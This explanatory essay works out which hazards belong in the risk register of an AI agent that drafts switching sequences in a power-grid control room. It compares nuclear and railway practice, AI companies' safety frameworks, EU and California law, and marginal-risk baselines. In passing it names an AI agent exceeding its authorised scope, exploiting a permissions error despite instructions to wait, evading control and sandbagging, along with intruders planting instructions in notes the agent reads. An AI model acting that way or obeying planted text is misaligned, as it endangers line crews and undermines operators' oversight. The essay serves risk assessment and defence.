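Hazards common to any comparable installation, such as a faulty diesel generator, probably don't belong in the risk register of a frontier AI deployment. AI specialists are unlikely to inspect a generator better than the facilities team does, and listing a fault in a second register doesn't fix it. They can usefully check the handover between the two registers. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Occupational And Nonradiological Hazards* (1992) told assessors who set ordinary hazards aside to refer to the existing analyses of them and list the standards that applied. On the railways, the European Commission lets a company that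 cannot carry out a safety measure itself transfer the hazard to another organisation, but only after that organisation has agreed.

The operator might only need to email each department to ask which row covers the hazard and who owns it. Neither would be able to name a row for the network outage, so the assessors would find the gap within a day or two.

Those compiling the register should also be wary of borrowing somebody else's exclusions. Assessors may leave out certain radioactive material when they decide a site's hazard category. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy addressed whether they could also leave that material out of the accident analysis. It said that the first exclusion did not justify the second, because the categorisation served a different purpose.

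An agent's vendor may leave customers' permissions out of its product assessment because it considers them the customers' responsibility. That may be reasonable for the vendor, but if the operator copies the vendor's list of hazards, permissions will be missing from both assessments.

### Do the controls still work?

Nuclear assessors face this question with certified transport containers. They can leave the contents out of an accident calculation only if they can show that the containers would work as intended under that accident's conditions. The certificate alone is not enough, because the site may have hazards that the containers' designers did not plan for.

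The control room's fire-extinguishing system works the same way whatever software the engineers use, but an AI agent may weaken the IT department's protection against stolen passwords. Suppose the security system raises an alarm when an account opens more than 200 records in an hour, because no engineer reads that quickly. The agent exceeds that rate all day, so after a week of false alarms an administrator switches off the alarm for its account. The IT register still lists the alarm as a control, but an intruder who steals the agent's credentials can read thousands of records without setting it off.

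The IT department's row was accurate when it was written, and the administrator had a practical reason for the change, but neither the row's owner nor the AI assessors looked at the control again.

But if the assessors have to re-examine every control before they can exclude a hazard, the exclusion may save little work. As in the railway method, they could keep the work manageable by looking only for deviations. They can ask the owner of each control what conditions it depends on. The password alarm is designed for accounts that act at human speed, and the plan for a power cut relies on engineers being able to write sequences by hand. The assessors can then check whether the agent changes any of these conditions.

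This might take one meeting with each department, much less work than fully analysing five hazards. It will miss any assumption that nobody realises they are making, so it would help to invite someone who has worked with the agent for a few weeks.

### Does the hazard cause an AI accident, or result from one?

The final premise requires a clear idea of which accident is meant. At a nuclear site, this is usually a release of dangerous material. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Hazard Identification* (1994), part of a worked example about a plutonium recovery plant, includes an ordinary hazard only if it is near that material and could contribute to an event affecting it. An analyst can walk around the plant and see which wires run near the material.

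For the control room, the corresponding accident is an unsafe switching command that the agent contributed to. The assessors have to trace data and permissions rather than rely on physical distance, because a crew member's phone 50 kilometres away is still "near" the agent if the agent reads messages sent from it. They also have to ask about each hazard in both causal directions.

| Shared hazard | Could it contribute to an unsafe command from the agent? | Could the agent cause it? |
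|---|---|---|
| Power loss | Yes, if the monitor loses power while the agent keeps working | Partly: a bad sequence could cut the mains supply but not disable the generator |
| Network outage | Yes, if the agent works from old measurements | Yes, if a bad sequence cuts power to communications equipment |
| Server-room fire | Unlikely, if the fire stops the connector and the approval screen together | Unlikely, because the agent controls nothing in the room |
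| Stolen credentials | Yes, if the intruder plants instructions in a maintenance note | Yes, if the agent copies a password into a summary that many people read |
| Misconfigured permissions | Yes, if they let the agent act outside its authorised scope | Only if the agent's account can change permissions |

Server-room fire is the only hazard here that looks like a good candidate for exclusion. It also fits the other reasons for exclusion, since the risk is no larger than before, the facilities team owns it and the extinguishing system works as it always did. The operator should still check what happens to sequences awaiting approval when the fire alarm sounds, because an engineer might approve one on the way out. If waiting sequences lapse when the engineers evacuate, the operator can reasonably leave the fire to the facilities team.

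The exclusion should state a condition under which the assessors must analyse the hazard after all. Moving the approval screen to another building would be a sensible condition, because a fire could then stop some parts of the deployment while others kept running.

Only part of the analysis of the remaining four hazards belongs in the AI register. The assessors can leave the generator's fuel and maintenance to the facilities team and write a row about the monitor stopping while the agent keeps running. The IT department can keep its password rules, while the AI register covers an intruder who writes instructions for the agent.

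A sceptic may think this test lets almost everything back in, because with enough imagination one can connect any hazard to any accident. For example, a small fire upsets an engineer, who sleeps badly for a week, and then a bad sequence gets through. If that connection counts, the operator will never exclude any hazard.

The existing rules address this with a threshold. The Department of Energy asks whether a hazard could contribute to a *significant* release, and ISO asks whether malfunctioning electronics *directly* caused the hazard. "Directly" would be a poor choice for the control room. The European Commission defines the word, in a part of its regulation about technical failures, as "without the need for additional failures to occur". Under that definition, the agent could hardly ever cause an accident directly, because an engineer also has to approve the bad sequence, so the operator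 would exclude most of the accidents it was worried about.

A threshold closer to the Department's would work better. The assessors could keep a causal link if the people who run the control room find it plausible and the result would be serious enough to need treatment under the operator's own criteria. The sleepless engineer would probably fail this test, and the intruder with a maintenance note would pass easily. Two teams may well decide borderline cases differently.

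The harder problem is that assessors can only rule out links they can think of. Control engineers have very little experience of how an AI agent behaves during a partial network outage, far less than electricians have of how wires start fires. Knowing of no link is therefore weaker evidence here than it would be at a nuclear site. The operator can partly compensate by treating its exclusions as temporary and asking both causal questions again whenever the agent gets a new tool, data source or model. This only works if the vendor announces its updates in advance. If it replaces the model without notice, engineers will be relying on exclusions that nobody has checked against the new one.

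## What AI companies and laws count as an AI hazard worth listing

The vendor of the control-room agent has probably published its own rules about which hazards to take seriously. AI companies began publishing such rules in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Sixteen companies promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR counts twelve companies that have published them. California and the European Union now also require developers of the most capable models to manage the largest risks and report how they do it.

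All these rules are for companies that build models, so the network operator doesn't have to follow them. But a busy assessor may well start from the vendor's list, which would leave out most of the nine control-room hazards.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) names three "Tracked Categories" of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tests its frontier models for these capabilities and has promised not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level in any of them until its safeguards are good enough.

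OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: thousands of people could die or suffer grave injury, or the economic damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI.
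- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once the outcome has occurred.

The fourth criterion excludes hazards that frontier AI shares with existing tools. An outcome is net new if it "cannot currently be realized as described" with "existing tools and resources" and without access to frontier AI. OpenAI gives tools available in 2021 as an example of existing tools. "As described" covers the scale of the outcome, the threat actor behind it and the cost.

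A failed generator or a server-room fire could already stop work in a control room in 2021, so neither produces a net new outcome. But OpenAI's test concerns the outcome rather than the cause, so it also excludes some hazards that only the agent introduces. Suppose the agent confidently reports a fault on the wrong line, an engineer approves its switching sequence, and a crew member dies. The test excludes this hazard, even though the cause is new, because switching mistakes were killing line workers long before 2021.

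A shared hazard can still count as net new because of the wording about scale, actor and cost. "An intruder with a stolen password causes a blackout" is not net new. "An intruder who knows nothing about power networks uses a stolen password to make the agent plan a region-wide blackout" might be, because such a person could hardly have planned one in 2021. Both descriptions could fit the same incident, so an assessor who writes short, general descriptions will exclude more hazards than one who writes specific ones.

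Severity is a much harder test for the control room's hazards to meet, and all nine in the example would fail on it alone. Suppose the agent's worst mistake leaves 500,000 households without power for three days, and each household loses $200 a day, for a total of $300 million. OpenAI's threshold is more than 600 times higher if "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. Some people who depend on medical equipment might die, but probably not thousands.

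Difficulty of measurement is an odd reason to leave a hazard out of a risk register. The operator can test how often the agent picks the wrong line by giving it old fault records. It would be harder to measure how often an engineer approves a sequence at four in the morning without really reading it, and that could easily be the bigger problem. Measurability makes more sense as a criterion for a company deciding which tests to run before each release, because the company can only run tests that exist.

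OpenAI also keeps a second list, called "Research Categories", for capabilities that don't meet all five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It includes long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (performing differently in a test than in real use). A control-room agent that acts outside its authorised scope somewhat resembles the first two, but on a far smaller scale than OpenAI envisages.

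The fifth criterion would exclude slow damage that people can repair. For example, if engineers gradually forget how to write switching sequences by hand, the operator can retrain them. The criterion would not exclude a crew member's death, which is immediate and irreversible.

OpenAI states that its other safety measures address many risks below the severity threshold. Some shared hazards can also matter when the company checks its safeguards. For example, a developer might argue that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could do no harm because its permissions are too restricted. A single misconfigured permission would undermine that argument. Permissions would never qualify as a Tracked Category, but whoever assesses this safeguard still has to examine them, just as nuclear assessors have to examine ordinary wiring that could start a fire near plutonium.

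### Persuasion leaves the list and returns

A company can also change which hazards it lists. Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, follows one such change at OpenAI. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four categories, each with a scale from low to critical: cybersecurity; model autonomy; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; and persuasion, meaning the use of models to convince people to change their beliefs.

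OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, in the version that introduced the five criteria. It explained that the framework covered harms that met its definition of severe, and that persuasion did not. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, the company said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Maynard objects that these responses were discretionary, with no published thresholds and no commitment to act when a model crossed one.

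In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* brought back much of the same subject under the name "harmful manipulation", which covers the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. The document explains how OpenAI meets its obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI also still uses the Preparedness Framework, which does not list harmful manipulation but which the company calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

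Maynard sees little evidence that manipulation suddenly became more likely between the two documents, and concludes that regulators had begun to influence the list. The timing supports this, but does not show that OpenAI was wrong to drop the category. Being on the new list may also change little. OpenAI estimates probability and severity for the other three categories in the document, but is still at an early stage with manipulation, which has no risk tiers. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better answer to many of these risks than testing before release.

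That position is reasonable, because an influence campaign also takes accounts, an audience and time, and a test of the model alone would miss most of this. Such a test would also miss most of what makes wrong advice dangerous in the control room, such as how tired the engineer is and what else is on the screen. But someone still has to list these hazards before anyone will monitor them.

Confident wrong advice would probably not count as harmful manipulation. The agent changes the engineer's mind about where the fault is, which sounds a little like the persuasion category of 2023, but it is mistaken and has no strategy. An assessor who assumed that "harmful manipulation" on a vendor's list covered misleading advice would leave a gap in the risk register.

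### How companies choose

Maynard compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He argues that four filters determine which risks companies include in their own frameworks: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. A risk that is filtered out can become an "orphan risk", which people recognise but the company's safety process isn't set up to handle. He calls the gap between the risks a company selects and those regulators select the "safety differential".

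The filters could plausibly apply in the control room. An operator could struggle to measure how carefully engineers read the agent's sequences. One crew member's death would look minor beside a national blackout. An outside auditor might be unable to confirm why the agent prioritized one fault over another. A vendor that promised a month's notice of every model update might fall behind a rival that updated overnight.

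Maynard's paper is a preprint. He openly describes producing it by rewriting a draft he had developed with Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which is one of the four companies he studied. A more important limitation is that published documents can show which risks a company left out but seldom why. OpenAI's own criteria include measurability and severity, so the evidence for those two filters is direct, but a company is unlikely to write that it dropped a risk because addressing it would cost too much.

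Maynard's four filters do not include novelty, although "net new" is the criterion that most clearly excludes shared hazards. Password theft is easy to measure and audit, and companies already spend money on preventing it, so it could pass three of the filters and still be missing from a list of AI risks because it is old.

A larger study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the frameworks of all twelve companies from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria, with higher scores for firm and detailed commitments. One researcher gave the initial scores for most of the criteria and a second for those on governance, and two others then checked the scores for consistency. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

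For risk identification, the median was 16 per cent, and OpenAI led with 32. The study's findings on this part are the most relevant to a risk register:

- Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four risk areas, usually drawn from cyberattacks, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
- Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, score above 10 per cent for explaining why they left other areas out.
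- Nine companies score zero for commitments to look for previously unknown kinds of risk, and the other three score no more than 10 per cent.
- No company publishes probability or severity scores for the risks it has identified.

The third result is the most worrying, because a company can only defend excluding a hazard if it already knows about it. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI, in an early framework, had a workstream for finding new categories of risk and admitted that its list was almost certainly incomplete. Some companies do a little more elsewhere in their frameworks. Meta describes periodic workshops that could add new risk areas, and the chipmaker NVIDIA describes a repository of potential hazards that it maps to its assets. NVIDIA's repository is the closest thing in the study to the register a network operator would keep.

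Low scores don't prove that a company manages risk badly. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the published frameworks, so they could have missed good internal practice or given credit for promises that nobody keeps. They also measured the companies against an ambitious standard from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and Campos is one of the study's authors. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework. But Stelling and colleagues published the reasoning behind each score, so readers can check the results.

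The operator should note which version of a framework it is reading. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026. The new version dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic published a long explanation of the change. Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, so it too has more than one account of its risks.

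Google DeepMind is the only one of the twelve companies whose framework covers all four areas the study looked for: cyberattacks, CBRN, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It added harmful manipulation in version 3.0, published in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework, so a company can still fit the subject into its framework. Google also made some definitions vaguer between versions 2.0 and 3.0. It had defined one threshold partly as doubling the pace of AI progress seen from 2020 to 2024, and it replaced this with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". The vaguer wording makes it harder for an operator to tell whether a new model has crossed the threshold.

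### Is a short list reasonable?

The companies have a good argument for keeping their lists short. OpenAI believes that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm, and it sets strict criteria for listing them so that the worst get enough attention. Each category needs tests, thresholds, safeguards and a description of how the harm could happen. Every extra category adds work before each release, and OpenAI now releases models more often than it used to. With forty categories, staff might check each one too quickly and miss a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

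Cohere also leaves out risks from AI systems that act or replicate on their own, because it considers the methods used to study those risks immature. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes the companies' frameworks as agile and practical, with features designed for frontier AI, but finds that they often don't explicitly state how they define risk or why they chose their thresholds.

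Critics think the lists leave out too much. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These are opinions about events with few precedents, and experts who study a risk may tend to rate it highly. But even if half of the 18 estimates were far too high, nine areas would remain, and most companies monitor four at most.

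The argument for a short list is strongest for expensive tests before a release. It is weaker as a reason to stop recording a risk, since adding a row to a spreadsheet takes almost no effort. OpenAI could have kept persuasion on a public list with a note that it would rely on monitoring, which is close to what it did in 2026. The network operator can do the same with wrong advice or a model update. Each row needs a description, an owner and some reason to think the controls work, but not every row needs a laboratory test.

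The operator should therefore treat a vendor's list as a short list of ways the model could contribute to a disaster anywhere in the world. The list is useful for that, but it would be a poor guide to what could go wrong in one control room during a storm.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

Most of the EU AI Act's duties on frontier models apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread at scale from the model to the businesses and people who depend on it.

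The words "specific to" plainly exclude the generator and the fire. Read strictly, they also exclude several hazards that come from the agent. For example, small, old language models can give confident wrong advice and follow instructions hidden in a document, so neither hazard is specific to the most advanced capabilities. On this reading, a hazard that couldn't exist without AI might still not count as a systemic risk.

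A looser reading would include risks that arise from advanced capabilities, even if weaker models pose them in milder form. An agent that can plan forty switching steps could do more damage by following a planted instruction than one that can only rank alarms. The Act's introductory text gives this reading some support. It mentions disruptions of critical sectors and lists a model's capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure among the risks to consider. It also states that a model's access to tools can affect systemic risk.

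Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act's binding duties. The Code names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same four categories. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks that their model could pose. This requirement addresses Stelling and colleagues' finding that companies almost never committed to looking beyond their fixed lists.

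The Code separates risks from their sources, which can include the tools a model can use and the amount of human oversight. A misconfigured permission could therefore be a source of systemic risk without being a systemic risk itself. If it let the agent operate the switches, it would belong in an account of how people might lose control of the agent. To write that account well, the vendor would need to know how its customers set permissions, but it may know only the general pattern.

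### Catastrophic risk in California

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says he and his colleagues chose similar thresholds for their own study because frontier AI laws use them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company also uses to comply with SB 53, sets the threshold for harm to people at more than 50 deaths and does not mention serious injuries in that threshold.

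The financial threshold is at least 200 times lower than OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. A regional blackout in a hard winter could conceivably injure more than 50 people. But the law also requires the model to do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
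- evade the control of its developer or user

Suppose the agent gives wrong advice in January, an engineer approves it, and 60 people die in unheated homes. This risk would probably fall outside the definition because, although the number of deaths is high enough, the agent did nothing on the list. Yet the risk depends entirely on the AI and is exactly what the operator should worry about.

Suppose a permissions error let the agent send commands without approval. Human oversight would be missing, but an honest mistake still wouldn't look much like murder or a cyberattack. If the agent had found the error and used it despite being told to wait for an engineer, someone could argue that it had evaded its user's control. A planted instruction or a stolen password could also result in the agent carrying out a cyberattack. The law therefore doesn't cover a shared hazard by itself, but such a hazard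 could help the model do something the law does cover.

Lawmakers also wrote three exceptions. A catastrophic risk does not include a risk from:

- information that the public can find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data
- lawful activity of the federal government
- harm caused by a frontier model together with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it

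The exception for public information resembles OpenAI's "net new" criterion. If an intruder asks the agent how a circuit breaker works and the manufacturer's manual is online, the answer adds little. OpenAI suggests comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, while the exception depends on what people can find now. A developer can't excuse its model under either test by pointing out that a rival's model would give the same answer.

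The exception for other software could cause disputes over control-room accidents. If the agent proposes a correct sequence and the switching software opens the wrong breaker, the exception should apply. But if the connector cuts off the warning about a crew and the agent drafts a sequence that kills them, the vendor could blame the connector, and the software firm could reply that the agent wrote the sequence. One crew is too few people to meet the threshold, but the same question would come up after a larger accident. The operator's register can describe the whole chain of events without settling who contributed materially.

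California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but it may also lead them to commit to less.

### Novel, or made worse

NIST uses a broader test. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use generative AI, and it covers risks "novel to or exacerbated by" the technology. The twelve risks it names include confabulation (NIST's term for confident false output), information security, problems in how people work with AI, and problems in how organisations combine components from different suppliers.

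"Novel to" covers much the same hazards as "specific to". "Exacerbated by" covers existing hazards that the AI makes worse. Three of the five shared hazards in the control room clearly qualify under "exacerbated by". Network outages and misconfigured permissions can do more harm with the agent than with the old software, and an intruder with a stolen password can now use the agent to plan switching sequences.

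Power loss is a borderline case, and the server-room fire doesn't qualify.

The table applies each test only to the control room, so a hazard marked "no" could still matter to a vendor with thousands of customers.

| Hazard | OpenAI's five criteria | EU systemic risk | California catastrophic risk | NIST profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power loss | No, the outcome is old | No | No | Perhaps, if engineers have lost practice |
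| Network outage | No, the outcome is old | No | No | Yes, the agent needs an extra link |
| Server-room fire | No, the outcome is old | No | No | No |
| Stolen credentials | No, too small, though perhaps net new | Only as a step towards another risk | Only if the agent then does something on the law's list | Yes, the intruder can do more |
| Misconfigured permissions | No, but they can undermine a safeguard | Only as a source of another risk | Only if they help the agent do something on the law's list | Yes, the agent may use them |
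| Hidden instructions | No, too small | Doubtful, weaker models also follow them | Only if they lead to a large cyberattack or similar | Yes, novel |
| Acting outside authorised scope | No, too small | Perhaps, as loss of control | Perhaps, if the agent evades control and the harm is large | Yes, novel |
| Confident wrong advice | No, too small and the outcome is old | Doubtful, weaker models also give it | Probably not, since an engineer approves it | Yes, NIST names it |
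| Changed behaviour after an update | No, too small | Doubtful | Probably not | Yes, novel |

The choice of words can determine whether a register includes a large risk. Suppose someone steals an engineer's password once every ten years on average, and the intruder does about $2 million of damage with the conventional software or $10 million with the agent's help. The agent then raises the expected loss by $800,000 a year, from $200,000 to $1 million. Suppose also that unannounced model updates cost the operator $300,000 a year. A register limited to hazards "specific to" AI would include the updates and leave out stolen passwords, although the agent's effect on password theft adds more than twice as much to the expected loss.

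"Made worse by" is therefore the better test for the operator, but it needs a minimum. For example, the agent's extra screen adds a few watts to the load on the backup generator, which is too small an increase to list. The operator could include a shared hazard when the increase alone would be large enough to need treatment under the operator's own criteria.

The operator also has to decide what "worse" is measured against. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes it as generally sensible for companies to compare the risk from their models with a baseline, such as a world in which the user has no AI model at all. Some companies have begun to use their competitors' models as the baseline, which can make the same risk look much smaller. In the control room, losing the vendor's link makes an outage worse than it was with the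 conventional software, but it would leave engineers who had always written their sequences by hand no worse off than before.

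## Choosing the installation to compare with

So far the comparison has been with the same control room running conventional software, but the operator could have chosen another baseline. GovAI lists several that AI companies use or could use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, a company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. The claim that "any comparable installation has this hazard" can be true for one baseline and false for another.

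### What marginal risk measures

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating and regulating AI risk, defines an AI system's risk as the harm to expect from it over a set period. Assessors multiply the probability of each outcome by the harm it would do, and add up the results. Marginal risk is the difference between two such totals:

marginal risk = risk with the AI system − risk in the baseline

Absolute risk is the total with the AI system, with nothing subtracted.

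People easily confuse the claim that a hazard also exists in the baseline with the claim that the AI adds nothing to it. In the formula, the first means that the baseline risk is greater than zero, and the second means that the difference is zero. Stolen passwords, for example, are a hazard with either the conventional software or the agent, but the agent adds an expected $800,000 a year.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers the same hazard. In one of its scenarios, criminals buy login details, then steal an organisation's data and demand money. Criminals did this before they had language models, so the study first estimates the risk assuming AI gives them no significant help, then estimates how much it rises if all the attackers make full use of AI. The control room's operator could borrow the method but not the numbers, because an intruder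 there would be misusing the operator's own agent.

Some hazards have no baseline risk to subtract. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes this point about scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The conventional software in the control room cannot use a tool for something nobody asked for, so the agent adds all of that risk.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, since 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 per cent more from shark attacks. Similarly, the agent adds $10,000 a year if it doubles a risk of $10,000 a year, but $300,000 if it raises a risk of $1 million by 30 per cent.

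### Three hazards against four baselines

Suppose the operator lists a hazard when the agent adds at least $250,000 a year to the expected loss. The operator tries four baselines: engineers who write every switching sequence by hand, the conventional software, the same agent running the vendor's previous model, and an agent running a competitor's model. The figures are invented.

The expected loss from **stolen credentials** is $1 million a year with the agent. It is only $100,000 in a control room without automation, where an intruder would have to know how to run an electricity network, and $200,000 with the conventional software. The vendor's previous model would help an intruder nearly as much as the new one does ($900,000), and the competitor's model would help just as much.

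**A network outage** costs $500,000 a year with the agent and $200,000 with the conventional software, which does not need the vendor's link. Engineers who always work by hand lose the same $500,000 as the agent's users, if those users have stayed in practice at working by hand. The previous model and the competitor's model also run in the cloud, so they fail in the same way as the new one.

**Wrong switching commands** cost $700,000 a year with the agent. Tired engineers working by hand make more mistakes ($900,000), while the old software's fixed templates prevent many of them ($400,000). The previous model was slightly better at this job than the new one ($600,000), and the competitor's model is better still ($400,000).

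| Hazard | No automation | Conventional software | Previous model | Competitor's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | On the list (+$900,000) | On the list (+$800,000) | Off (+$100,000) | Off (no change) |
| Network outage | Off (no change) | On the list (+$300,000) | Off (no change) | Off (no change) |
| Wrong switching command | Off (−$200,000) | On the list (+$300,000) | Off (+$100,000) | On the list (+$300,000) |

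The control room is the same in every column. All three hazards are on the list when the comparison is with the conventional software, and none are when it is with the previous model, although the operator still expects to lose $2.2 million a year to these hazards.

Comparing with a competitor's model is not always lenient. In this example, the competitor's model is better at switching, so the comparison puts wrong commands on the list. But an operator that may choose which competitor's model to use can make the comparison lenient by choosing a bad one.

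The best baseline depends on the decision. If the operator is deciding whether to use an agent at all, it should compare the agent with the conventional software it would otherwise run. Nobody is proposing to go back to hand-written sequences, so the $200,000 improvement over them is a weak argument for the agent. If the operator is deciding whether to accept Tuesday's update, the previous model is a sensible comparison, but it cannot show whether using the agent was a good idea in the first place.

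### Why assessors compare at all

Estimating only the absolute risk is often harder than comparing it with a baseline, though it spares the operator from having to choose one. GovAI explains that there is little evidence for estimating the probability of catastrophes, because they are rare and depend heavily on context, and that a comparison can still be informative when both absolute figures are uncertain.

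The system being replaced can be just as poorly understood. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) present *MARIA*, a framework for comparing an AI system with the process it replaces, and note that a traditional evaluation requires the right answers for both. Those answers may arrive late, cost too much or never become known, especially for an old system that people consider safe by convention. The control room may have no record of how often its conventional software proposed a poor sequence that an engineer then corrected. The assessors could still run last winter's faults through both systems and have engineers examine the cases where the proposals differ. This would give them some evidence of which system is worse, though it would miss any mistake that both make.

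Comparison also helps avoid rejecting an improvement because it is imperfect. If a control room wrote every sequence by hand, an agent that cut the expected loss due to wrong commands from $900,000 to $700,000 would be worth considering, even though the remaining loss is large and some of the mistakes could kill people.

### What the railways allow a comparison to prove

European transport regulators have long used a relative standard, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Engineers call it GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). French law uses a close variant called GAME, in which the last word is *équivalent*. A decree of May 2003 made the principle compulsory for urban systems such as metros and trams, according to an earlier guide from STRMTG, the French state's technical service for guided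 transport.

The current guide, STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), covers new systems and modifications to old ones. The overall level of safety for passengers, staff and third parties must at least match the existing level or that of comparable systems. Several restrictions keep this from becoming an easy test:

- A tram project cannot take credit for passengers who would otherwise have travelled by road. Roads are so much more dangerous that this would lower the standard for every future tram.
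- It cannot offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments, with fewer individual ones, such as trams hitting pedestrians.
- The reference system needs a good operating record, and the project has to identify every difference from it, much as under the EU railway rules.
- The comparison has to take account of improvements in good practice since the older system was built.

An innovative design may have no suitable installation to compare with. The project then has to show that it follows recognised good practice or carry out an explicit risk analysis. The same would apply to hazards that arise because the agent reads free text.

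The ban on counting road passengers would be useful in the control room because it would stop the operator from using hand-written sequences as the baseline. The operator retired those sequences years ago, and almost any software would look good beside them. Suppose the agent shortens hundreds of small power cuts but slightly raises the chance that a crew member touches a live line. The French ban on offsetting would also stop the operator from citing the shorter power cuts as a reason to leave the crew's risk out of the register.

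GAMAB is a poor precedent for comparing a model with whatever a competitor has released. A railway's baseline must have a good safety record and rise as good practice improves, whereas a competitor's model becomes part of the baseline as soon as it is released, even if its safeguards are weak. GovAI observes that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers. It does find a partial parallel in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a virus that others already handle may add relatively little risk, but those laboratories work under strict regulation.

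### How small increases add up

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide AI companies' baselines into two groups. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They find that companies do not consistently specify which one they use, and warn that with post-AI baselines each model can look safe enough while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

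The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the same problem in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It calls the problem "risk creep" and says that increases too small to cross a threshold individually may compound. The Forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the companies are admitting a problem with their own methods.

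Suppose a rule lets each release carry up to 20 per cent more risk than the one before. The agent starts with an expected loss of $1 million a year from stolen credentials, and every new release adds the full 20 per cent.

| Update | Increase over the previous model | Expected yearly loss | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1,000,000 | 1.00 |
| 1 | $200,000 | $1,200,000 | 1.20 |
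| 2 | $240,000 | $1,440,000 | 1.44 |
| 3 | $288,000 | $1,728,000 | 1.73 |
| 4 | $346,000 | $2,074,000 | 2.07 |
| 5 | $415,000 | $2,488,000 | 2.49 |

If each update raises the risk by 20%, the risk after *n* updates is 1.2ⁿ times the original. Five updates would multiply it by about 2.5, even though each one passed. If the vendor updated the model every month, the risk would be almost nine times the original after a year.

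This is the most the rule allows, and actual updates may well reduce the risk. A dollar limit on each update would slow the growth without stopping it. With a limit of $250,000, the third update in the table would fail, but five updates that each add $250,000 could still raise the loss to $2.25 million.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It objects most strongly when developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, compare each release with their previous one.

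Comparison with competitors can hide a large total risk even if nobody's model gets worse. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so each one's marginal risk should be at most ten times smaller than the total. The post's author replies with an example of three developers, each independently 80 per cent likely to cause a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2 per cent. With only two of the developers, it would be 96 per cent, so each developer could correctly put its own marginal risk at 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

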